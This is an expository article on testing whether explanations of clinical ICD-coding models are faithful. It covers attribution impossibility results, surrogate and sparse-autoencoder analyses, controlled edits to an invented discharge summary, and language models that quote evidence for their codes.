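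Tests of AttInGrad showed that when a model is retrained with different random seeds, attention-based highlights vary about three times as much as gradient-based ones. Some of that variation could be faithful, because two training runs may produce models that assign the same codes for different reasons. Deleting words can show whether the models differ or only their highlights do. Suppose one model's highlight is "fibrillation" and another's is a line break. If removing every mention of the diagnosis lowers both models' probabilities for the code by the same amount, and removing the line break changes neither, the models behave alike and the second highlight is unfaithful. If removing the line break does change the second model's probability, perhaps because the encoder has stored information there, the highlight is faithful even though no coder could use it.

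### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better methods might pass more of these tests, but for some questions there is a mathematical limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the score it would have on its own.

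The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model responds to changes in one input near its present value, for example whether it responds at all. Any rule for deciding between two possible answers has a sensitivity and a specificity, the shares of cases it gets right when one answer or the other is true. In the worst case,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

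A coin flip achieves equality, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

For example, if a model has only one input, completeness fixes that input's score at $f(x) - f(b)$, where $b$ is the baseline. Let $b = 0$ and $x = 1$. Suppose one model outputs 0.5 everywhere, while another falls from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.1 at 0.8, then climbs steeply back to 0.5 at 1. The input gets a score of zero in both cases, although the first model ignores it and the second is highly sensitive to it at $x$. Because the score also reflects what the model does far from $x$, someone who sees only the score can't separate that from the model's behavior near $x$.

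The result assumes that the input can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the type of model can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can. Because this is a worst-case result, it doesn't show that integrated gradients is wrong about any particular coding model.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of them. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include text models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, a 2026 study, offers some evidence from a language model. It altered 116 of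 the model's internal features and compared the effects with the attribution scores. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated weakly with the size of an effect, at between 0.26 and 0.28, and did not significantly predict whether a feature would push the output up or down.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover deleting a word, which is a simpler change because a token is either present or masked, but a similar gap exists there. Suppose a phrase raises the probability by 0.3 when the rest of the summary is visible and lowers it by 0.3 when the rest is hidden. If we treat the phrase and the rest as two players, the phrase's Shapley value is the average of the two effects, which is zero. Deleting the phrase from the real record would still lower the probability by 0.3.

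Gradients still give the right answer for small enough changes, and most methods are correct for linear models. Anyone with a specific question can also test it directly by changing the input and running the model again. In an example with ten inputs and a model whose output can't change abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the inputs matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but questions about particular words need far fewer. A reviewer can check whether the model would still assign I48.91 without "amiodarone" with one extra run, and no attribution score can answer that question more reliably.

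It also helps to score related inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result for scores on separate inputs, which holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but finds that scores for whole groups can succeed. For a repeated diagnosis, scoring all the mentions as one group gives the full effect of removing them. Someone still has to decide which passages belong together. If the doctor wrote the diagnosis down, a search for its name and abbreviations would find most of the relevant passages. If the model infers the condition from a drug, a laboratory value and a symptom on three different pages, there is no comparable set of terms to search for.

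## Finding out whether a model relies on unsound evidence

A highlight on "amiodarone" in one discharge summary is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general, because the attribution method may be wrong or the drug name may matter only in that record. Before claiming that a model assigns I48.91 (unspecified atrial fibrillation) because of a drug name, a reviewer needs to find the same pattern in many records and then show that changing the drug name changes the prediction. Highlights and other summaries of the model's behaviour can suggest what to test, but only editing the text can confirm that the model relies on it.

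### Collecting suspects

The simplest first check is to run an attribution method on every record where the model proposes I48.91 and list the words that most often score highest. Drug names will probably appear on the list, since Beckh and colleagues found several among the highlights they examined. A heading or a doctor's sign-off high on the list would be more worrying, because neither has a medical connection to the code.

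A model's errors can also suggest that it relies on unsound evidence, and checking them requires no attribution method. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) looks for shortcuts in language models that extract social factors, such as drug use, from clinical notes. It sorts the notes by whether the patient really used substances and compares the models' false-positive rates between the groups. For coding, a reviewer could take patients without atrial fibrillation and split them by whether the summary mentions amiodarone. If the model wrongly assigned I48.91 to 30% of those with the drug and 1% of those without it, that would strongly suggest that the model relies on the drug name. It wouldn't prove it, because patients who take amiodarone have other heart problems, and the model could be responding to the words that describe those.

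Accuracy gaps between groups of patients are weaker clues. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (Jones, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports on three models trained to assign ICD-10 codes to MIMIC-IV summaries. The best of them had a micro-F1 of 59% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 73% for those aged 70 to 89, but almost the same score for men and women. The age gap doesn't show that the model uses the patient's age, because young patients have different illnesses. The study found that scores were lower for groups whose mix of codes differed more from the average, while the size of the group made no significant difference.

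### Imitating the model with word counts

Tallies of highlights inherit the faults of the attribution method. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, avoid attribution altogether by training a simple model, called the student, to reproduce the probabilities of a coding model, called the teacher. The student never sees the hospital's codes. For each code $\ell$ it is a linear regression on word counts:

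$$\log \hat{p}_\ell(x) = c_\ell + \sum_w \theta_{\ell,w}\, n_w(x)$$

Here $n_w(x)$ is how many times word $w$ occurs in summary $x$, and $\theta_{\ell,w}$ is the word's weight for the code. If "amiodarone" had a weight of 0.7 for I48.91, each mention would roughly double the student's estimate, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. The weights are the same for every patient, so a reviewer can read a code's strongest words from one list. Training needs only the teacher's outputs, so the method suits a commercial tool whose inner workings are secret.

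The list is useful only if the student imitates the teacher well. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested this with three teachers: DR-CAML (a variant of CAML), HAN (a recurrent network), and TransICD (a transformer that covers only the 50 most common codes). The last two columns below compare yes-or-no decisions, one for the student and the other for an ordinary logistic regression that learned from the hospital's codes rather than the teacher's outputs.

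| Teacher | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Linear correlation (Pearson) | Micro-F1 against teacher, student | Micro-F1 against teacher, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| HAN | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| TransICD | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The students rank predictions in much the same order as their teachers, but they match the teachers' probabilities less closely and often differ on whether to assign a code. Some of these differences may come from the 0.5 cut-off, which could be a poor choice for the students' outputs. The logistic regression matched HAN's decisions better than HAN's own student did. Two models trained on the same hospital's records will agree on many codes anyway, so agreement on decisions is weak evidence that a student reproduces behaviour specific to its teacher.

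Wood-Doughty and colleagues' 2021 version of the study swaps the two correlations for DR-CAML. The later version is probably right, because Kendall's tau is 0.61 in both versions and tau is normally lower than Spearman's correlation, which is 0.79 in the later version and 0.50 in the earlier one.

The plausibility scores are much less certain. Wood-Doughty and colleagues had no clinician to rate the student's explanations, so they trained a classifier on one physician's ratings from Mullenbach and colleagues' study of CAML. It matched the physician's ratings 67% of the time, while always answering "not informative" would have matched about 55% of the time. The classifier rated 52 of the student's 99 explanations as informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML. The 95% intervals, 34 to 54 and 34 to 53, overlap almost completely, and Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the methods essentially indistinguishable.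 The 2021 version reported 65 informative explanations for the student and a statistically significant lead.

A list of single words can't reveal some kinds of fault. The word "hypertension" adds the same amount whether or not "no" comes before it, so the student can't show whether the teacher handles negation. When two words nearly always occur together, the student may also give all the weight to the wrong one. In one case of depression, DR-CAML's explanation included "suicide attempt" and "depression", while the student's was a passage about a psychiatry evaluation. Before using the student for a single patient, a reviewer should at least check that it and the teacher agree on that patient's code.

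### Splitting activations into readable features

Another approach is to look inside the coding model. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) try to explain why attention in a PLM-ICD model highlights the word "and" as evidence for a postoperative wound infection. They suspect that the vector for "and" holds several ideas at once, and use dictionary learning to separate them.

Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token's vector $x$ as a sum of a few standard components. It first computes a list of activations $f$, then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

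$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i h_i$$

Training sets $W_e$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the components $h_i$, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Each component and its activation form a feature. Wu and colleagues interpret a feature by listing the tokens that activate it most. For "and" in the wound example, they found one feature for conjunctions and prepositions, one for the removal of damaged tissue and one for wounds that fail to heal. This supports the idea that the encoder stores information about nearby text in words that mean little by themselves.

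To connect a feature to codes, they subtract it from a token's vector, replacing $x$ with $x - f_i h_i$, and record how far each code's probability falls. A reviewer could search the results for a feature that responds to heart-rhythm drugs and strongly affects I48.91.

Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the autoencoder, L1 and SPINE, which differ in how they keep the activations sparse. They compared them with simpler ways of splitting the vectors, including principal components, a standard statistical method, and a random encoder. These are four of their tests:

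| Test | L1 | SPINE | Principal components | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the top code's probability, relative to changes in all other codes | 0.326 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.002 |
| Highlighted stop words whose code the features identified | 91% | 89% | 53% | 37% |
| Codes that boosting a feature could switch on | 3,449 | 3,681 | 511 | 3,681 |
| Unrelated token that experts spotted among five | 49% | 56% | 41% | 44% |

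The first test removed features from the tokens that attention had highlighted. A high ratio means the removal affected the top code but had little effect on the others. The dictionaries scored best, but only slightly better than principal components and than removing the whole token, which scored 0.316.

The stop-word result is more impressive. For each uninformative word that attention highlighted, Wu and colleagues checked whether the code in question was among the top ten for one of the word's strongest features. Some matches come easily, since the random encoder reached 37%, but the match rate was far higher at 91%. However, the words and the links between features and codes seem to come from the same set of summaries, so the rate might be lower on new records.

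In the third test, they gave the model a blank document and raised one feature at a time to a high value. The random encoder switched on as many codes as SPINE did, so triggering a code doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. They then repeated the stop-word test using the codes each feature had switched on. SPINE identified 89% of the codes and the random encoder 26%, which is better evidence that SPINE's features correspond to medical ideas.

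In the last test, a physician and a medical scientist in training saw four tokens that activate a feature and one random token, and had to pick out the random one. With the dictionaries, they were right about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so many features are probably not readable enough to show a reviewer.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder can't rebuild the vectors perfectly and that the dictionary may lack concepts the model uses. Finding no feature for heart-rhythm drugs therefore doesn't rule out that the model relies on them. They also examined only the last layer, where the encoder has already mixed information from different words. A drug-related feature in the vector for "and" shows that the vector contains information about drugs, but not which word in the summary it came from.

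Some researchers instead design the coding model around named concepts. *ShifaMind* (Sved and Lu, 2026) uses 160 of them, including "fibrillation", "anticoagulation" and "insulin". A version that predicted codes only from the 160 concept scores reached a macro-F1 of 0.16 on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-IV. ShifaMind reached 0.71, about the same as LAAT, by passing much richer information to the final step. The concept scores that clinicians see come from a separate part of the model that isn't used to predict the codes, so a high score for "fibrillation" can't by itself explain the model's prediction of I48.91.

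### Restricting the input to clinical entities

Removing irrelevant text before training can keep a model from relying on it. In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) use one model to find disorders, procedures, abnormal findings, drugs and other clinical entities in MIMIC-IV summaries. A second model judges whether each entity is present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about someone else. They drop absent and hypothetical entities as well as normal findings, and label a relative's disease as family history. They then combine what remains with standardised section headings to form a short version of the summary.

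The median summary shrank from 1,627 words to 353. Douglas and colleagues then trained one coding model on the full summaries and another on the short ones, which contained only entities. Micro-F1 was 59.6 with the full summaries and 58.8 with the short ones, while macro-F1 dropped from 26.1 to 24.8. The differences are statistically significant but small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

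This shows that the entities contain nearly enough information to reach the full-text model's accuracy, but not that the full-text model uses them. If patients with atrial fibrillation often come from a ward whose template has an unusual sign-off, the full-text model could rely partly on the sign-off, while the entity-only model, which isn't given it, learns to rely on the diagnosis. Both could get the same F1. Douglas and colleagues found that each model did better than the other on some codes, which suggests that the two work somewhat differently.

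The method rules out some shortcuts, since the new model can't use a sign-off that the filter has removed. The model can still use drug names and section headings. Douglas and colleagues measured how much drug names help by training on smaller sets of entities. Adding drugs to disorders and procedures raised micro-F1 by 1.2 points but lowered macro-F1 by 1.0. Some of the gain in micro-F1 may be legitimate, for instance on codes that record long-term drug use.

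They also looked at the highlighted evidence for 200 codes that the model had wrongly proposed, which the usual overlap scores leave out:

| Highlighted evidence for a wrongly proposed code | Share |
|---|---|
| Covers the code's whole description | 45% |
| Covers part of the description | 26.5% |
| Insufficient, often a device or drug linked to the code | 17% |
| Belongs to a related code that the model missed | 11.5% |

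The 17% are good candidates for a test of drug and device names. The 45% are harder to interpret, because the hospital may have left out a code that the text supports, or the code may be wrong even though the highlight is convincing. Douglas and colleagues produced the highlights with AttInGrad and extended them to whole entities. They say this improves plausibility but doesn't directly address faithfulness, so the table can't show what caused the errors.

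### Editing the invented summary

In a controlled edit, the reviewer changes one fact in a summary, keeps the rest the same and runs the model again. The edited summary should read like something a doctor could have written, unlike the masked text in a deletion test. The reviewer should write down the expected result before rerunning the model, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

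In the invented summary, the drug name is the main suspect, so it makes sense to run every other edit twice, once with amiodarone in the medication list and once without it:

| Change to the rest of the summary | Expected if the evidence is sound | Observed, amiodarone kept | Observed, amiodarone deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| "three days of fever" becomes "four days of fever" | about 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
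| Both mentions of atrial fibrillation deleted | below 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Both mentions negated ("No atrial fibrillation") | below 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Both mentions deleted, "Father had atrial fibrillation" added | below 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Age changed from 58 to 88 | about 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| "man" changed to "woman" | about 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| "Discharge medications:" changed to "Medicines to take home:" | about 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

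The model's biggest fault is its reliance on the drug name. Amiodarone alone keeps the probability at 0.86 when the summary doesn't mention the diagnosis, so the model would propose a code that no coder could support from the text. The opposite error is just as serious, because the probability is only 0.38 when the summary states the diagnosis twice but doesn't list the drug. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would miss a well-documented condition.

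Only the last column shows the negation fault. With amiodarone in the summary, the probability stays at 0.89 after negation, but the drug could account for all of that. Without the drug, the model gives 0.38 with the diagnosis stated, 0.35 with it negated and 0.04 with it left out. The words "atrial fibrillation" raise the probability almost as much with "No" in front of them as without it. The model makes the same mistake with the father's diagnosis.

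Age has a smaller effect. Changing the age to 88 raises the probability by only 0.04 with amiodarone in the list, but by 0.12 without it. In both columns, the change adds about 0.5 to the score before the sigmoid function converts it to a probability. The sigmoid is flat near 0 and 1, so the same increase in score changes a confident prediction less than an uncertain one. Tests of age or sex are therefore more sensitive on records with uncertain predictions.

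Changing the sex or the heading affected the model's output no more than changing the length of the fever did, so this summary provides no evidence that the model relies on either.

### Making the edits fair

An edit has to change a fact everywhere it appears. In the invented summary, "58-year-old" is the only clue to the patient's age, but a real record may also contain a date of birth. Changing "man" to "woman" also means changing the pronouns, and perhaps leaving out any record that mentions a prostate. Deleting the two mentions of atrial fibrillation can leave a phrase about heart monitoring, which is an indirect sign of the condition.

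*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for this kind of behavioural testing, in which the tester examines a language-processing model only through its inputs and outputs. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. The quality of each test still depends on how the input is edited. An unrelated paper, also titled *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), evaluates language models on clinical questions. It tests demographic effects by adding a sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of a case. When the original case doesn't open with an age, the program uses 45, even if the patient is a newborn. If the answer changes for such a patient, the cause may be the contradictory age rather than the patient's race. The paper calls its method a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention.

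Every set of edits also needs a comparison, such as the change from three days of fever to four. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that audits commonly report how many answers change when a patient's demographics change, but rarely how many change when the input stays the same. A language model that generates text can answer the same question differently each time. A classifier such as PLM-ICD normally gives the same probabilities for the same input, but adding or removing words shifts its segments, which can change the probabilities. A coding classifier should therefore be tested with a harmless edit of about the same length as the edit being studied.

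A single summary can reveal a fault, but a reviewer needs to test many to estimate how often it affects the model's codes. Suppose a reviewer replaces amiodarone with an unrelated drug in 200 summaries for which the model proposed I48.91. If the model withdraws the code in 38 of them, but in only 4 when the reviewer makes a harmless edit instead, the drug name determines whether the model proposes the code in roughly 17% of these cases. The reviewer should also add amiodarone to summaries of patients without atrial fibrillation and count how often the code appears, because removing the drug name can't show how many wrong codes adding it would cause.

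### What tests on clinical models have found

The most thorough demographic test here concerns a related task, predicting a patient's eventual diagnoses and risk of death from the admission note. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) made several copies of a test set of 9,829 MIMIC-III notes and compared three transformers' average predictions on each copy. Every patient was female in one copy and male in another, and further copies covered other genders, ages and ethnic groups. Because each copy contains the same patients, real differences in illness between the groups can't explain the results.

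The three models were almost equally accurate at predicting diagnoses, with areas under the ROC curve between 82.8% and 83.8%, but they responded quite differently to the edits. A hospital choosing among them by accuracy alone would not have seen these differences. PubMedBERT, the most accurate, was also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. It gave higher probabilities for high blood pressure and drug abuse when the note described the patient as African American, while the other two models gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses after the same edit. PubMedBERT also predicted most diagnoses less often for transgender patients, a group with only seven cases in the training data.

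In the age results, the models oddly predicted a higher risk of heart-rhythm disorders, the group that includes atrial fibrillation, at age 73 than at 74. A list of highlights would hardly reveal this. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the models treat each age as a separate word, without capturing that the numbers are consecutive.

Some of these effects are reasonable in a model that predicts diagnoses. Older people have more heart-rhythm disorders, so a doctor estimating risk on admission should take age into account. But when a finished stay is coded, the doctor has already recorded the diagnosis, and the patient's age adds nothing to it. A coding model should therefore give nearly the same answer after such an edit, except for codes that depend on age or sex, such as those for newborns or pregnancy.

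There is less evidence about age in coding itself. *A Novel Method to Metigate Demographic and Expert Bias in ICD Coding* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes an 84-year-old woman whom a coding model wrongly gave the code for atrial fibrillation after surgery for a ruptured aorta. Zhang and Wang attribute the error to her age, because the code is common among elderly patients in the training data. To correct such errors, they train part of the model to predict codes from demographic text alone, then subtract that part's influence from the final prediction. A second correction removes what they regard as irrelevant specialist knowledge.

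The example doesn't establish that age caused the mistake. The model still made the mistake with the demographic correction alone, and only both corrections together fixed it. Across the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III, leaving out the demographic correction lowered micro-F1 only from 71.7 to 71.6. A direct test would have been to change "84 year old" to "44 year old", adjust the date of birth and check whether the code disappeared.

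Negation is worth testing separately because average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles it. When Douglas and colleagues kept negated and hypothetical entities instead of filtering them out, their model's micro-F1 fell by only 0.1 points, although macro-F1 fell by 1.2. A model could therefore mishandle many negated conditions with little effect on its micro-F1. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), general language models were only about 50% accurate on negated prompts. On these prompts, the accuracy of one model, OLMo2, dropped sharply early in training before partly recovering, which suggests that it had learned to favour the positive answer. A coding classifier learns a different task and may do better or worse, but testing it by changing "atrial fibrillation" to "No atrial fibrillation" takes seconds.

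### Why a good predictor can be poor evidence

A model that relies on amiodarone to predict atrial fibrillation has learned a real correlation. Suppose 1,000 patients in the training data take the drug and 900 of them have a code for atrial fibrillation. Training rewards the model for using the drug name because predicting the code from it is right nine times out of ten.

The drug name is still only an indirect sign. The code is right for 900 patients and wrong for the 100 who take the drug for another reason. Even when a prediction is usually right, the code needs a stated diagnosis, because it is supposed to record what the doctor diagnosed, not what the patient probably has.

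How well a drug name predicts a diagnosis also depends on how each hospital prescribes the drug. If another hospital uses amiodarone mainly for rhythm disorders of the lower chambers of the heart, perhaps only 500 of its 1,000 patients on the drug will have atrial fibrillation. The model would still assign the atrial fibrillation code with the same confidence. The words "atrial fibrillation" in a doctor's assessment are more reliable evidence because they mean the same thing at both hospitals.

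A link like this can still be useful outside the coding model. A separate tool could use it to flag summaries that list amiodarone without a rhythm disorder and, instead of assigning a code, suggest that the coder query the doctor.

### What a passed test leaves open

Researchers who plant a cue know which word to look for, but nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real model. For example, the edits to the invented summary would never reveal reliance on a particular surgeon's name, because none of them changes a surgeon's name. The methods for collecting possible shortcuts reduce the risk of missing one, but each can still miss some, because word counts can't represent negation and a dictionary may lack the relevant feature.

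A shortcut can also go unnoticed when the summary contains good evidence. Suppose a model relies on the diagnosis when the summary states it and on amiodarone when it doesn't. Deleting the drug from summaries that state the diagnosis would change nothing, so the model would seem to ignore the drug. Its reliance on amiodarone shows only when the reviewer deletes the diagnosis as well. Duplicate cues can hide a shortcut in a similar way, for instance when the summary also lists the drug under a brand name.

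Even a well-designed test can miss rare faults. If a shortcut affects 1% of records, a random sample of 200 will miss it about 13% of the time, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. When none of $n$ randomly chosen records shows a fault, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1.5% for 200 records. This limit applies only to the edit, code and kind of record tested, and the hospital will need to repeat the tests if it retrains the model.

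## Language models that quote evidence for their codes

PLM-ICD outputs only probabilities, so a reviewer needs a separate attribution method to find the text behind a code. A language model can quote its evidence alongside each code. For the invented summary, it might write "I48.91" (unspecified atrial fibrillation) and next to it "Atrial fibrillation monitored on telemetry", which a coder can find in the summary in seconds.

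A quotation is more text from the same model, and it may have played no part in the choice of code. An attribution method instead calculates its scores from the model's internal numbers or from its responses to altered text, so the scores are measurements of the model, even though they may be wrong.

### Whether the quotation comes before or after the code

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and on everything the model has written so far. What a quotation can show therefore depends on when the model writes it. Let $x$ be the record, $c$ a code and $e$ the quotation offered as evidence:

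| Design | Probability of the output | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Code first, then justify | $p(c \mid x)\,p(e \mid x, c)$ | Nothing about how the model chose the code |
| Quote first, then code with the record in view | $p(e \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, e)$ | The quotation was available when the model chose the code |
| Quote first, then code from the quotation alone | $p(e \mid x)\,p(c \mid e)$ | Once the quotation was fixed, nothing else in the record affected the code |

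When the code comes first, the written quotation can't have influenced it, although the quoted passage may have. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues got evidence from Gemini for codes it hadn't chosen. The code-forecasting system in *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026) also writes its explanations only after locking its predictions.

If the model writes the quotation first, the quotation can affect the code, but the model can still ignore it. If $p(c \mid x, e)$ is the same for every quotation $e$, the quotation had no effect on the code. Readers can't tell from the finished output whether this happened. By the chain rule, the first two products in the table both equal $p(c, e \mid x)$, so either order can produce exactly the same pairs of codes and quotations.

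Coding from the quotation alone gives the strongest guarantee, provided the coding step really runs without the record, but it leaves two gaps. The quoting step read the whole record, so "amiodarone" may have led the model to look for a mention of atrial fibrillation. A short quotation can also lose its context. If the model quotes only "hypertension" from "No hypertension", the coding step doesn't receive the "No". Douglas and colleagues' entity-only model is close to this design, but it codes from one filtered list covering the whole summary, including drugs, rather than from a separate quotation for each code.

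### Span-Centric Learning

In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a language model to quote evidence from a record first, then assign codes with the record still in its input. Their method, Span-Centric Learning, is based on the premise that a model can learn most of what it needs to know about codes from short phrases, and needs only a few full documents to learn how to find such phrases in a long record.

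They built the library of phrases in three steps:

1. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a larger language model, the MIMIC-IV summaries and asked it for a passage that directly supports each of the hospital's codes. It found none for 20.6% of about 1.77 million code assignments. They kept up to ten of the most frequent passages for each code.
2. They added terms from the official alphabetical index and the official code descriptions. For rare codes, the larger model also wrote new phrases by adapting those of neighbouring codes, for example by changing the side of the body.
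3. A language model judged whether each phrase sounded like clinical writing and supported its code. The larger model replaced the rejected phrases until all of them passed.

Human evaluators agreed with about 97% of the approvals on both criteria, in a sample of 4,645 phrases. The test of support covers details such as severity and anatomy but doesn't explicitly require a stated diagnosis, so the judging model determined whether a drug name could pass as evidence for a disease.

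The model, a version of Llama with eight billion parameters, first trains on 200,000 isolated phrases, learning to write the code for each. It then trains on 248 full documents, 181 from MDACE and 67 from ACI, a set of outpatient notes. Coders had marked the evidence in MDACE, but a language model supplied it for ACI. The model learns to write each quotation before its code or codes and their official descriptions. In this second stage, every batch mixes one document with 15 phrases, because training on documents alone lowered micro-F1 from 57.2 to 43.8.

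Zhang and colleagues compared the result with earlier systems, scoring predictions over all 70,000 or so diagnosis codes. One of these systems was ICDAgent, which Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAGENT*, built from two cooperating language models. These are the micro-F1 scores, in percent:

| System | ACI | MDACE |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 21.0 | 54.8 |
| Code Like Humans, using GPT-5 | 57.2 | 46.0 |
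| ICDAgent | 46.6 | 50.9 |
| Span-Centric Learning | 67.3 | 57.2 |

The lead over PLM-ICD is small on MDACE, which comes from the same hospital as most of the training data, and very large on ACI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD had adapted too closely to the MIMIC-IV records. Training took 22 hours on one processor, compared with 252 hours for the same language model trained on about 120,000 full documents.

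Quoting evidence seems to help the model assign codes. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the 248 documents, without the phrase library, adding the quotations to the training text raised micro-F1 from 36.8 to 43.9. The model may choose better codes because it has just written the relevant words. It may also have learned from the marked evidence during training which parts of a record matter, in which case it would code better even if it ignored its own quotations. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

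Training on phrases is another reason to expect the quotations to affect the model's codes. In 200,000 examples, the model's only input was a phrase, so it had to learn to code from short pieces of text. This makes it more likely to use a quotation it has just written, but a full record contains many other cues it could use instead, including the drug list.

### How the quotations were scored

Zhang and colleagues tested the quotations on MDACE, comparing the full method with a version trained on documents alone. Intersection over union is the number of tokens two passages share, divided by the number that appear in either.

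| Measure, % | Documents only | Documents and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation occurs word for word in the record | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Any overlap with human evidence | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| Intersection over union above 0.5 | 47.0 | 54.2 |
| Recall, matched by GPT-5.1 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| F1, matched by GPT-5.1 | 67.4 | 71.9 |

The last two rows depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-5.1. It received the quotations and the human evidence as two lists, removed duplicates, then matched passages that referred to the same clinical finding. This avoids penalising a model for quoting the second mention of a diagnosis when the coder marked the first. But the instructions were lenient, and Zhang and colleagues don't report checking the matches against human judgement.

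The two lists also contained no codes, so if the model quoted "atrial fibrillation" and attached the code for a different rhythm disorder, the quotation could still count as a match. The F1 of 71.9 shows that the model mostly quotes the findings that coders mark, but it doesn't measure whether the model attaches the right code to each one. It also can't be compared with the token-level scores for AttInGrad or PLM-ICD, because those methods had to highlight the right tokens for a given code.

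The recall and F1 figures imply a precision of about 70% for both versions. The phrase library seems to have helped the model find more of the evidence without making its quotations more precise.

### What other systems return

KREL (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a coding system built around GPT-4o that quotes from the note at two stages. The model first extracts diagnoses from the note, together with the passages that mention them. A search through the ICD hierarchy finds about 467 candidate codes per note, and a ranking model cuts these to 49. GPT-4o then rereads the whole note alongside the candidates, the passages and some coding rules, and keeps about ten codes. For each, it writes the code, then a verdict, then one or two new quotations.

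The quotations a reviewer sees are therefore written after the code, even though the process began with evidence. The earlier passages affected which candidate codes reached the final step, but GPT-4o could have chosen among them using any part of the note.

Chen and colleagues checked the final quotations on 61 MDACE discharge summaries. Every correctly predicted code had at least one quotation, and for 90.6% of these codes, a quotation contained the words a coder had marked for that code. Unlike the GPT-5.1 matching, this check tied each quotation to its code, but it covered only the 286 correct codes. KREL also proposed 304 codes that were not in the reference set, so nobody assessed the quotations for more than half of its codes.

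*Code Like Humans* describes a system with a similar structure. One step copies snippets from the note, and the next uses them to look up terms in the alphabetical index, which supplies the candidate codes. Two further steps narrow the candidates down using the full note and the coding guidelines. A code can't become a candidate unless a snippet led to it, which is a stronger guarantee than quoting evidence first usually gives, but the snippets don't determine which candidates the system finally picks.

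Starting from snippets could also lead to missed codes, because some required codes have little or no text to quote. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, ran the same system with Claude Opus 4.6. It reached a micro-F1 of 0.56 on rare codes, against 0.23 for PLM-ICD, but scored only between 0.01 and 0.03 on codes for injuries and their external causes. For these cases, the guidelines often require a companion code, such as one for the place where the injury happened, even though no phrase in the note points to it. The same language model scored between 0.28 and 0.36 when it could search the official code tables freely.

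ICDAgent uses two models. A coding agent proposes codes with preliminary rationales, and a critical agent checks and refines them. Yin and colleagues trained the critical agent with a reward that depends on the quality of the rationale, so that it learns to tell correct from incorrect reasoning. This could well produce better arguments for the codes. But if the critical agent rewrites a rationale without changing the code, the new rationale does not better explain how the coding agent chose that code.

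### Three checks on a quotation

A reviewer or developer can check a quotation in three steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does the quotation occur in the record?
2. Does it support the code?
3. Does the code change when the quoted evidence is removed?

A program can do the first check by searching the record for the quoted text, but it will reject some harmless changes. For example, Zhang and colleagues' model wrote "Astha" for "Asthma" and "ventricular fibrillation" where the record had "vtach/vfib arrest". The model also shortened "anemia" to "emia", which a plain character search would wrongly accept, so the program should compare whole words. Li and colleagues' program instead aligns each generated passage with the closest text in the record. This allows for small errors, but a tool that does this should show the coder the record's own words so that a loose match isn't mistaken for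 an exact quotation.

The second check needs the coding rules and the sentence around the quotation, which may contain a "No" that the quotation leaves out. Support can also be partial. In *MKE-Coder* (2025), a study of Chinese medical records, coders judged that nearly half of the sets of evidence only partly supported their codes. A quotation might establish pneumonia, for example, but not the organism that the code names. The coder can then look for evidence of the organism.

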